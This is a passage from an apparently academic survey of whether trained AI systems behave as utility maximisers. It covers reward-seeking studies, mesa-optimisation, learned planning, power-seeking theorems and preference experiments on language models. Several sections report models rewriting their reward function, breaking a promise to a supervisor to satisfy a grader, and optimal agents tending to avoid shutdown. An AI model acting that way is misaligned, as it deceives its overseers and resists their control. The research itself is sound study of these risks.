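Language models raise a different difficulty. The cleaning robot starts without any concept of reward, so the first updates can't strengthen thinking aimed at getting reward. But a language model has already learned from a lot of text about how developers train AI. In an early attempt at a programming task, it might write that an automatic checker will probably run certain tests, and then write code to pass them. If the answer earns a reward, the update strengthens this reasoning as well as the programming. Turner later conceded that he had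 overlooked this.

Turner still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't spontaneously produce a true reward optimiser. He defined this as a system that interferes with its reward signal and, in more than 70 per cent of clear choices, prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers at Anthropic led a model step by step from flattering users to a task where it could rewrite its own reward function. The model rewrote the function in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials, which fits Turner's prediction.

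It is usually hard to tell what a model is aiming at, because a model that tries to please its grader acts the same as one that tries to help its users whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these aims by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

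The models were checkpoints, versions saved at different stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that left out safety training. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewards task completion, and 24 per cent after learning that it rewards honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87 and 9 per cent of the time, respectively. Believing that the grader rewards task completion rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one.

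Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, again rose during training, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. To check the method, they trained three models to please a known authority. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models.

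This doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, since the late checkpoint finished its task and left the grader alone. The test also doesn't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim. But the result counts against a simple version of Turner's argument, in which reward shapes behaviour without ever becoming something the system aims at. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the tendency might grow because working out what the grader rewards is a single strategy that scores well on many different tasks.

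Some evidence also comes from inside networks. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that steering its model Claude Fable 5 against an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was contributing to the model's choices.

This result is more interesting for the as-if reading than a list of shards, because "Do what the grader probably rewards" is short and predicts the model's behaviour on tasks where nobody has yet observed it. The rule is still incomplete as a utility function, because it doesn't specify what the model will do when it detects no sign of a grader.

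### When training would produce a search

Training on a reward may produce a network with a set of habits, or one that compares alternatives and picks one. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when the second would happen in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an *optimiser* only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans and scores them by an objective that it explicitly represents. This is close to the literal reading, except that the search doesn't have to cover every option.

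The definition of an optimiser excludes many useful things. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Most image classifiers are similar, since a training algorithm searched for their parameters and the finished network just applies them. If training produces a network that searches, "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls it a *mesa-optimiser* and the objective it uses its *mesa-objective*.

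They expect such networks mainly because a search can handle situations that training never covered, and because one search procedure can replace many stored answers. In the earlier example of the walker on a grid, storing a 200-step route through one maze takes 400 bits, at 2 bits per move, while a simple planner takes about 2,400 bits. For a single maze, training that favours compact solutions should find the stored route. For 100 mazes, the routes take 40,000 bits and the planner still takes 2,400, as long as it receives each maze as input. Varied tasks, large networks and a preference for compact solutions therefore all make learned search more likely.

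Limits on running time, however, make a network less likely to learn to search, because looking up an answer is faster than searching for one. Programmers can also provide a search outside the network, so the network gains less by learning its own.

The mesa-objective may differ from the reward, as with the robot that heads for green things instead of exits. In a new environment, a network that searches could then competently pursue the wrong goal, whereas one that relies on memorised moves would probably just fail.

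Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network with an internal search will have a coherent objective, but they note that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. A program that looks up perfect chess endings has a coherent objective without searching, so search isn't necessary. It may not be sufficient either, since a network could search for cheap flights in one conversation and for elegant proofs in another, without anything that ranks the results of both.

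### Look-ahead in a chess network

In 2019, researchers could mostly only speculate about whether training produces networks that search. Chess later provided a good test because researchers know what planning in chess looks like. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the part of the network that proposes moves, with the search switched off. This part chooses each move in a single pass through its 15 layers, and plays well enough for a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

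Good play might come from recognising patterns, so the researchers needed positions where that was probably not enough. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. In each puzzle the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. They tested whether the network uses information about the player's second move when it chooses the first.

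Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal values, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. The researchers changed each puzzle slightly so that a different move became best, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered version into the original run. If this made the network's answer worse, that square's original activations held information the network needed.

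The square where the player's later move lands was unusually important. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The square where the first move lands and the altered square also mattered, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

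Jenner and colleagues also found a route for this information. Attention heads are parts of the network that move information between squares, and one head in the twelfth layer often carries it from the later move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5. That is enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. A probe, which is a small model trained to read the network's activations, could identify the player's later move 92 per cent of the time.

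Together these results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in the positions tested. But the authors chose those positions because they seemed to require it, and don't claim that Leela looks ahead everywhere. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

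Looking ahead along one good line also falls short of searching, which involves comparing alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) goes further and reports signs that the network considers more than one sequence of moves and uses information from up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned priors, general preferences acquired in training, can override the look-ahead. For example, a network with a strong preference for safe moves could work out a winning sacrifice and still not play it, so someone who assumed that the look-ahead controlled every choice would predict the wrong move.

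### Plans in a puzzle and in a poem

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push may make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game purely from rewards, without being given a planning algorithm or a model of the game's rules. Its three layers each run three times before every move, so it can keep working on a plan as it plays.

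The researchers trained probes to predict, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the probes' outputs map the routes the network is about to take. The network built these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed any that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers added a different route to the activations, the network often followed it. The plans also improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

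This comes closer to search than the chess result does, because the network revises its plan after finding a problem. But it searches only for routes that put boxes on targets within one level. Bush and colleagues did not find a part of the network that assigns values to outcomes in general, and a network that is only given Sokoban levels would gain little from one.

Language models produce text one word or part of a word at a time, but this doesn't rule out planning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The researchers replaced parts of the network with an approximation that is easier to interpret, and traced how its components influenced one another. These components, called *features*, are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

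The first line of the couplet ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The planned word therefore affected the earlier words in the line as well as the last one.

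The model had represented at least two possible endings and generated a line to fit one of them. This is planning over about ten words, towards a goal that came from the poem. Anthropic reported that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, so the method could miss a great deal.

Experimenters have found networks that represent future steps and use them to choose present ones, sometimes comparing a few alternatives. They have not found a utility function that covers every situation a network faces, or a calculation of expected utility over the outcomes of every available action. Failing to find these is weak evidence that they are absent, especially in large language models, where most of the computation is still poorly understood. But the plans found so far are local, and none needed a global utility function to work.

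### Mixtures of habit and search

*Mechanistic Utility Maximisers are Infeasible* reaches a similar view by considering how much computation maximisation requires. Because exact maximisation requires too much, the essay conjectures that real agents rely mostly on learned heuristics, with some planning for particular tasks. It leaves open whether such agents come closer to maximising a simple utility function as they improve.

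A simple case shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a system repairs programs by proposing changes out of habit and then running tests to choose between them. If each proposal has a 0.2 chance of being a good repair and the tests always recognise one, ten proposals succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89,$$

and twenty with probability 0.99. More computation brings the system close to the best result. But if the best repair requires an idea that the system proposes once in a million attempts, a thousand proposals will find it only 0.1 per cent of the time. Searching harder brings the system closer to the best of the actions that its habits suggest, which may be far from the best action there is.

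Training can improve the habits as well. Programs like AlphaZero search from a position and then train the network to propose the moves that the search selected. The next search starts from better proposals and finds better moves. In chess this has produced steadily stronger play, and the limiting reading describes the process well. Chess games have an unambiguous result, and a program can play as many practice games as its computing time allows.

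Without a reliable score, the same process can converge on a different result. If the tests for a repair are incomplete, a longer search is more likely to find a change that passes them without fixing the fault, for example by storing the expected answers. The system then gets closer to maximising its test results but may get further from what its user wanted. Training pushed the models that learned to follow their grader in this direction.

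An assistant might get better at each of its tasks without converging on a single utility function. It could spend years learning to plan cheaper journeys and write faster programs without ever settling how much money a second of running time is worth. It needs a consistent answer only if its tasks make it trade one against the other often enough for mistakes to seriously hurt its performance. A mixture of habits and search could therefore approach maximisation within each kind of task while its choices between different kinds remain inconsistent.

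## Which conclusions survive when maximisation is only approximate, 2018 to 2026

The trained networks that researchers have examined mix habits with some planning, so at best they approximate a maximiser. How much this matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. A physicist who ignores friction can predict quite well how fast a ball will be rolling at the foot of a short ramp, but would also predict that the ball will roll for ever on level ground, which is false however slight the friction is.

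In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed comparing models that simplify the world differently and trusting the results they share. The best defence of the utility-maximiser model takes a similar approach. Its defenders can admit that no real system maximises exactly, as long as the conclusions they care about change little when the system makes mistakes or follows another rule.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

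The most important of these conclusions is that capable agents will tend to stay running and gain control over their surroundings, as Omohundro had argued informally. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent follows an optimal policy in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, each with a reward. They asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

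Suppose Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him and the game ends, or right, where he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. Death gets the 10 in two of them, so dying is optimal in those two and surviving is optimal in the other four.

The argument does not depend on the numbers 10, 5 and 0. If a reward function makes death the best outcome, swapping the rewards for death and the cherry makes surviving optimal. Different functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many shuffled versions favour surviving as favour dying.

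The general theorem is about agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of long-run outcomes, such as states in which the agent can remain. Suppose that exchanging some states would turn $D'$ into part of $D$, and that the agent's other long-run outcomes involve different states. Then, for every reward function,

$$N(D) \ge N(D'),$$

where $N(D)$ is the number of shuffled versions of the function that make something in $D$ better than everything in $D'$, and $N(D')$ is the number for which the reverse is true.

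Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. If there are at least two other states where it could remain, most ways of shuffling rewards among the states favour one of those, so an optimal agent tends to avoid being switched off. By the same reasoning, a robot tends not to stay forever at any one spot in a room. But it can pass through that spot on its way elsewhere, whereas it can't pass through shutdown.

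Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent can get from it across many reward functions. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, a state that offers a free choice between two final states has 2/3, and one that offers three has 3/4. But moving to a state with more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, one move leads to a state with access to three final states, and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The first move leads to more power, but the second is optimal two times out of three, because one of the two nearer final states usually has the highest reward.

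### Three options against one

An agent can choose action A, which keeps three outcomes open, or action B, which leads to one. If the four utilities are independent random numbers from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so a maximiser has a 75 per cent chance of choosing A.

Now suppose that on 20 per cent of occasions the agent tosses a coin between A and B. It then chooses A with probability

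$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.70.$$

This assumes that the agent makes no mistakes after it has chosen A. If it also picks at random among the three outcomes on 20 per cent of occasions, and takes this into account beforehand, then keeping options open is worth less to it. With utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 0.75 and a random one averages 0.5, so A is worth $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.70$ on average. The probability that B's utility is lower than A's value is also 0.70, because a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 falls below any value $x$ with probability $x$. Adding the coin tosses at the first choice brings the figure down to

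$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.66.$$

For an error rate $\varepsilon$ at both choices, the result is $0.5 + 0.25(1-\varepsilon)^2$. An agent that acts at random half the time still prefers A slightly, at 56 per cent. The preference weakens gradually as $\varepsilon$ rises and vanishes only when the agent's choices are completely random.

### Decision rules that do not maximise

An agent can fall short of maximising by making random slips or by following a different rule altogether. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that many such rules produce the same tendency to seek power. The rules must be *retargetable*, which means roughly that changing what the agent values can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. More precisely, a rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if, whenever it favours $A$, there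 are $n$ ways of shuffling the utilities that make it favour $B$, and these shuffles never produce the same utility function twice. At least $n$ times as many shuffled utility functions then make the rule favour $B$ as make it favour $A$.

The table shows five rules applied to Pac-Man, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for the three outcomes. The Boltzmann rule chooses each outcome with probability proportional to $e^{\text{utility}}$. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes with utility of at least 3.

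| Rule | Chance of surviving if death has utility 10 | If death has utility 5 | If death has utility 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Minimiser | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Random outcome | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The averages are equal because none of these rules favours an outcome for anything except its utility. Across all the ways of shuffling the utilities among the three outcomes, each rule therefore chooses each outcome equally often, and two of the three involve surviving. In the example with actions A and B, all five rules would choose A 75 per cent of the time on average.

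The 70 per cent figure was lower because that agent sometimes chose a random action. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to turning a steering wheel at random, as opposed to driving to a random destination, which requires being able to drive.

The tendency depends on whether the system chooses among final outcomes and has little to do with rationality, since even a minimiser shows it. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player can climb up or down, go left or right, or jump. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down at the start. A system that assigns utilities to its five immediate actions will choose one of the other four under most ways of shuffling those utilities, and die. A system that assigns utilities to the screen it will see after 1,000 steps will usually survive and leave the first room, because far more screens are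 possible outside that room than inside.

The same distinction explains why Shah's twitching robot is harmless, since its utility function rewards exact movements and not final outcomes.

Choosing among distant outcomes takes skill. DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere could not redirect it to them. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much more of the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable. If so, the tendency to keep options open would grow with capability. This resembles the limiting reading, but it doesn't require systems to come closer to maximising expected utility.

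The theorem does not cover some realistic decision rules. Simon's house seller accepts the first satisfactory offer, while the satisficer in the table picks at random among all satisfactory outcomes. If a system always considers B first and finds half of all outcomes satisfactory, it will choose B at least half the time, even though A leads to three outcomes. Trained systems that propose actions out of habit may well behave like this.

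Another example is the *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximising. It ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, such as the best tenth. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for a quantiliser that starts from a list in which every option is equally likely. Taylor instead proposed starting from actions a person might plausibly take. If only one in a thousand of these would disable an off switch, a quantiliser that picks from the top tenth disables it at most one time in a hundred, however useful that would be.

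### Nobody draws goals at random

A more basic objection is that "most" in these theorems means counting every way of shuffling the utilities once, but engineers don't choose reward functions by shuffling. Suppose that 95 per cent of the goals that training produces rank "shut down when asked" highest, and that B is the action that allows shutdown. A perfect maximiser then chooses A only 5 per cent of the time. Three quarters of all the shuffled utility functions still favour A, but this no longer helps predict what the system will do.

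Turner and colleagues anticipated this objection, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI will seek power. Turner later argued that reward doesn't become a system's goal. If he is right, a theorem about most reward functions may not apply to the goals that those rewards instil. Turner and Tadepalli could only speculate that changing the reward would change the goals in a similar way.

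The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024) that an agent with random goals would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and allow more choices later. He found no such bias towards gathering resources or self-improvement, and concluded that the biases he did find support predictions of catastrophe weakly at best.

Gallow also warned that one can make the claim about power true by definition. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is bound to be useful. The interesting questions are whether agents will sacrifice anything for power, and whether one can identify the more powerful option without knowing what the agent wants.

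### How far power can be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, keeps the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility, although he doubts the argument that optimisation must produce such agents. He assumes much less than Turner and colleagues about the agent's situation and goals. The agent makes a finite sequence of choices, with a finite number of possible final outcomes. An observer knows nothing about the agent's utility function except that it isn't indifferent to everything, and considers any shuffled version of a utility function as likely as the original.

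For Tarsney, an agent's power depends on which lotteries over final outcomes it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it. In that case, the agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach that position.

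The condition that one position includes everything another offers holds fairly well for survival, because an agent that stays alive can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. It also holds for free information, which an agent can always ignore. But it fails for most real choices, which close off some possibilities while opening others.

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of all random agents. Imagine ten possible outcomes and two offers. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the remaining nine equal chances. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/4 and gives each of the others 1/12. The better offer depends on whether the agent is hard to please:

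| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine outcomes equally (utility 1) and dislikes one (utility 0) | 1 | 11/12 |
| Likes one outcome (utility 1) and cares for none of the others (utility 0) | 1/9 | 1/4 |

When agents are offered a choice between ruling out an outcome and favouring one, they will rule one out if most of them are easy to please and favour one if most are hard to please. An observer who knows nothing about their goals therefore can't tell which offer gives them more power, if power is meant to predict what they choose.

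The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would tempt most maximisers unless they already expected a very good result or had to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, the theorem predicts much less. He adds that gaining power needn't mean taking it from others. For example, if friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings.

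His results also weaken if the agent only approximately maximises, so that it may ignore differences in expected utility up to a margin $\lambda$. If a more powerful position offers 0.01 more expected utility and $\lambda$ is 0.05, the agent may not take it, although an exact maximiser always would. His results about near-absolute power weaken less, because the gain in expected utility is usually large.

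### What competence reveals about a world model

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem about what an agent must know to be good at many tasks. The theorem covers agents that are only approximately optimal. They assumed that the agent can see the state of its environment, which has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, and that it can get from any state to any other. For every goal with up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, so an agent with $\delta = 0$ is optimal and one with $\delta = 0.1$ loses at most a tenth of that chance.

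They proved that anyone who can see which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can work out a model of its environment. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method resembles asking someone to bet. Suppose a button turns on a green lamp with an unknown probability. The agent must pull one of two levers and then press the button 100 times. It succeeds if it pulls the left lever and the lamp lights at most $k$ times, or if it pulls the right lever and the lamp lights more than $k$ times. The agent can't influence the lamp, so it should pull the lever for the more likely result. If it pulls the right lever when $k$ is 29 and the left lever when $k$ is 30, the unknown probability is likely close to 0.3. An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ may sometimes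 bet on the less likely result, but only if the two are nearly equally likely, so it still has to switch levers near the correct value of $k$.

For a true probability of 0.5, the guarantee improves with the length of the goals as follows:

| Longest goal, $n$ | Largest error if $\delta = 0.1$ | Largest error if $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.010 |

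Increasing $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 has little effect on the guarantee. Task length matters far more, and for two-step goals the guarantee is useless. Richens and colleagues also proved that goals an agent can achieve in a single step need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities. For example, an agent choosing between two buttons only needs to know which is more likely to work.

The theorem applies only to agents that do reasonably well on *every* goal up to the given length, which excludes an AI system that fails completely at a few of them. In the paper's experiments in a small artificial environment, the method still recovered a good model from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

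The result supports describing the agent as if it had beliefs. It doesn't show that the network contains a model, because a giant table listing the right action for every goal would also pass the test. It also implies nothing about what the agent wants, since the user supplies the goals. A system could therefore have an accurate model of the world without a utility function of its own.

### What one setting reveals about another

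Recovering a world model requires seeing a system's choices for a great many goals, but observers usually see it pursue one goal in one setting and want to predict what it will do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Richens and Tom Everitt worked out how much such observers can infer. They begin with a favourable case, in which the observer knows the system's utility function, the system maximises its expected utility, and its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the original setting.

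In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure, which has two possible levels, also affects the result. In the original setting, 40 per cent of patients are at level 1, and treatment 1 works for all of them while treatment 0 works for half. Doctors now want to use the system on patients taking a second drug that puts them all at level 1.

The other 60 per cent of patients had never been at level 1 during training, so nobody has seen how they respond there. Treatment 1 certainly works for the original 40 per cent, and could work for anywhere between none and all of the others. Its overall success rate is therefore between 0.4 and 1. By the same reasoning, treatment 0 has a success rate between 0.2 and 0.8. Treatment 1's advantage could be as low as

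$$0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$$

or as high as $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Two AIs with different beliefs about the untested patients could behave identically in the original setting and then choose different treatments in the new one, even if both maximise perfectly.

The uncertainty shrinks if the new setting resembles the old one. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients were already at level 1. Treatment 1 worked there for patients who make up 80 per cent of the whole population, and treatment 0 for patients who make up 30 per cent. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all the remaining 10 per cent and treatment 0 works for all of them. Its advantage is still

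$$0.8 - (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4,$$

so a maximiser will not choose treatment 0. For an approximate maximiser, the corollary is that an observer can rule out a decision only if its guaranteed disadvantage is greater than $\lambda$. With a margin of 0.2, the observer can still rule out treatment 0. With a margin of 0.5, the system might choose either.

Relaxing the other assumptions also widens the range. In the original example, treatment 1's advantage could be as low as −0.4. If the AI's beliefs may differ slightly from the observed frequencies, the lower limit falls to about −0.55. If the AI has learned to pursue its own notion of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90 per cent of the time when that measure indicates health, the advantage is guaranteed only to be no lower than −0.64. If the observer knows that something about the patients has changed but not how, no amount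 of past behaviour can rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues also found ways to narrow the range, such as watching the AI in several settings or learning which variables influence one another. However, they prove that behaviour alone can't reveal some beliefs, including whether the AI thinks its decisions are fair, if fairness means that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

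### Sorting the conclusions

Some conclusions about exact maximisers depend on abilities that no real agent has. An exact maximiser always benefits from more options, but Turner and colleagues give an example in which a limited agent doesn't. One door leads to two final states that are easy to reach. Another leads to three, but reaching two of these requires a single correct action out of an astronomically large number. If the reward for each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an optimal agent gets 3/4 on average from the second door and only 2/3 from the first. An agent that can't find the hidden actions averages 1/2 from the second door, so it should choose the first. Similarly, a person buying a lottery ticket could make a choice that wins the jackpot but has no practical way to identify it.

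The next table sorts the main conclusions by what happens to them when maximisation is only approximate.

| Conclusion about exact maximisers | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged over shuffled goals, they mostly end up where more outcomes are available | Survives | It holds for any rule that compares final outcomes by their utilities alone |
| Being good at many long tasks requires an accurate world model | Survives | The error bound grows only slowly as performance gets worse |
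| Behaviour in one setting may leave behaviour in another open | Survives | Approximation adds to the uncertainty |
| They choose three options over one 75 per cent of the time | Weakens | With 20 per cent random choices, the figure is 70 or 66 per cent |
| They always take a position that extends their power in every direction | Weakens | The gain has to be large enough to affect the choice |
| They never choose a decision that is certain to be worse | Weakens | The same margin applies |
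| Every additional option is useful to them | Fails | A limited agent may be unable to find or use it |
| Their utility function is enough to determine their choice, apart from ties | Fails | The choice also depends on which actions the agent considers, and in what order |
| They defect throughout a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length | Fails | Players with limited memory can sustain cooperation |

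Whether real AI systems will tend to avoid shutdown depends less on how exactly they maximise than on whether they choose by final outcomes and on which goals their training produces. An agent that compares distant outcomes and cares about some that it can reach only while running has a reason to stay on, even if it often makes mistakes, but one that chooses among habitual responses may have no such tendency, however skilled it is.

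## Choice experiments on language models, 2025 to 2026

Whether a system has a reason to avoid shutdown depends on its preferences, which can't be determined from theorems about shuffled goals. Preferences are easier to study in language models than in most machines, because a researcher can describe two outcomes in words and ask the model to choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with hundreds of outcomes and reported that large models' choices fit a utility function, and that the fit improves with model size. This would be direct evidence for the limiting reading.

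### Fitting utilities to noisy answers

The researchers' list contained 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they described two of these outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answer "A" or "B". They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They usually asked each question ten times and in both orders, because a model doesn't always give the same answer.

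An ordinary utility function would make a model pick the better outcome every time, so it can't fit answers that vary. Mazeika and colleagues used a *Thurstonian model* instead, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

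$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $z$.

Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and a kayak has a mean of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The means differ by 0.6 and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.36} = 1$, so the model should choose the horse over the kayak with probability $\Phi(0.6) \approx 0.73$. If an apartment in New York has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the model should choose it over the horse with probability 0.79 and over the kayak with probability 0.95.

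There are 124,750 pairs of outcomes, but the fit uses only two numbers per outcome, or 1,000 in all. The fit can fail, because no set of means can reproduce circular preferences. The researchers asked about only some of the pairs, concentrating on those that looked close, and tested the fitted utilities on choices they had left out of the fit.

### What changed as the models grew

Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of triplets in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triplets, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are cycles. Larger models also chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four narrower sets of outcomes, such as saving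 lives in different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and set.

Mazeika and colleagues also measured the utilities of lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared them with the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, which expected utility theory requires them to equal. The gap was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for instance when one outcome was a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election and others were victories by particular candidates.

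Larger models also seemed to value some situations as means to others. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios in which two starting situations led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations came closer to what those probabilities implied. The match disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

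One result conflicts with the others. When models chose between $1,000 now and some other amount after a delay, larger models' answers fitted *hyperbolic discounting* better, and exponential discounting worse, than smaller models' answers did. Exponential discounting reduces a payment's value by the same percentage for each month of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, the percentage is larger for the early months, so preferences can reverse as time passes.

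Suppose an agent divides a payment's value by $1 + 0.1n$ if it arrives in $n$ months. It would rather have $1,000 now than $1,500 in a year, because

$$\frac{1{,}500}{1 + 1.2} \approx 682.$$

But if both payments are five years further away, they are worth $1{,}000/7 \approx 143$ and $1{,}500/8.2 \approx 183$, so it prefers the larger sum. It could therefore be money-pumped, paying a small fee to exchange a claim on the $1,000 for a claim on the $1,500, and another fee five years later to change back. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models whose answers produced no consistent curve, and no model went through such a reversal. Still, on this measure the larger models were further from the consistency that the limiting reading predicts. Humans also tend to discount hyperbolically.

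### A ranking that need not guide action

A program that always chooses the option that comes first in the alphabet never produces a cycle, and a utility function fits its choices perfectly, including choices among new outcomes. The program would probably fail a test that used lotteries. But a program that scored how pleasant each description sounds, and averaged the scores weighted by probability, would pass that test too. A good fit shows that a model's answers come from something like a single scale, but not whether that scale affects anything else the model does.

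Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple probe could predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations, and that the probe was more accurate on larger models. The activations therefore contain information about how the model will rank outcomes, but this doesn't show that the model uses this ranking when it chooses what to do.

The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, while a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so 36.6 per cent of the time. These answers are better evidence than more choices between "A" and "B", but the model is still only describing what it would choose.

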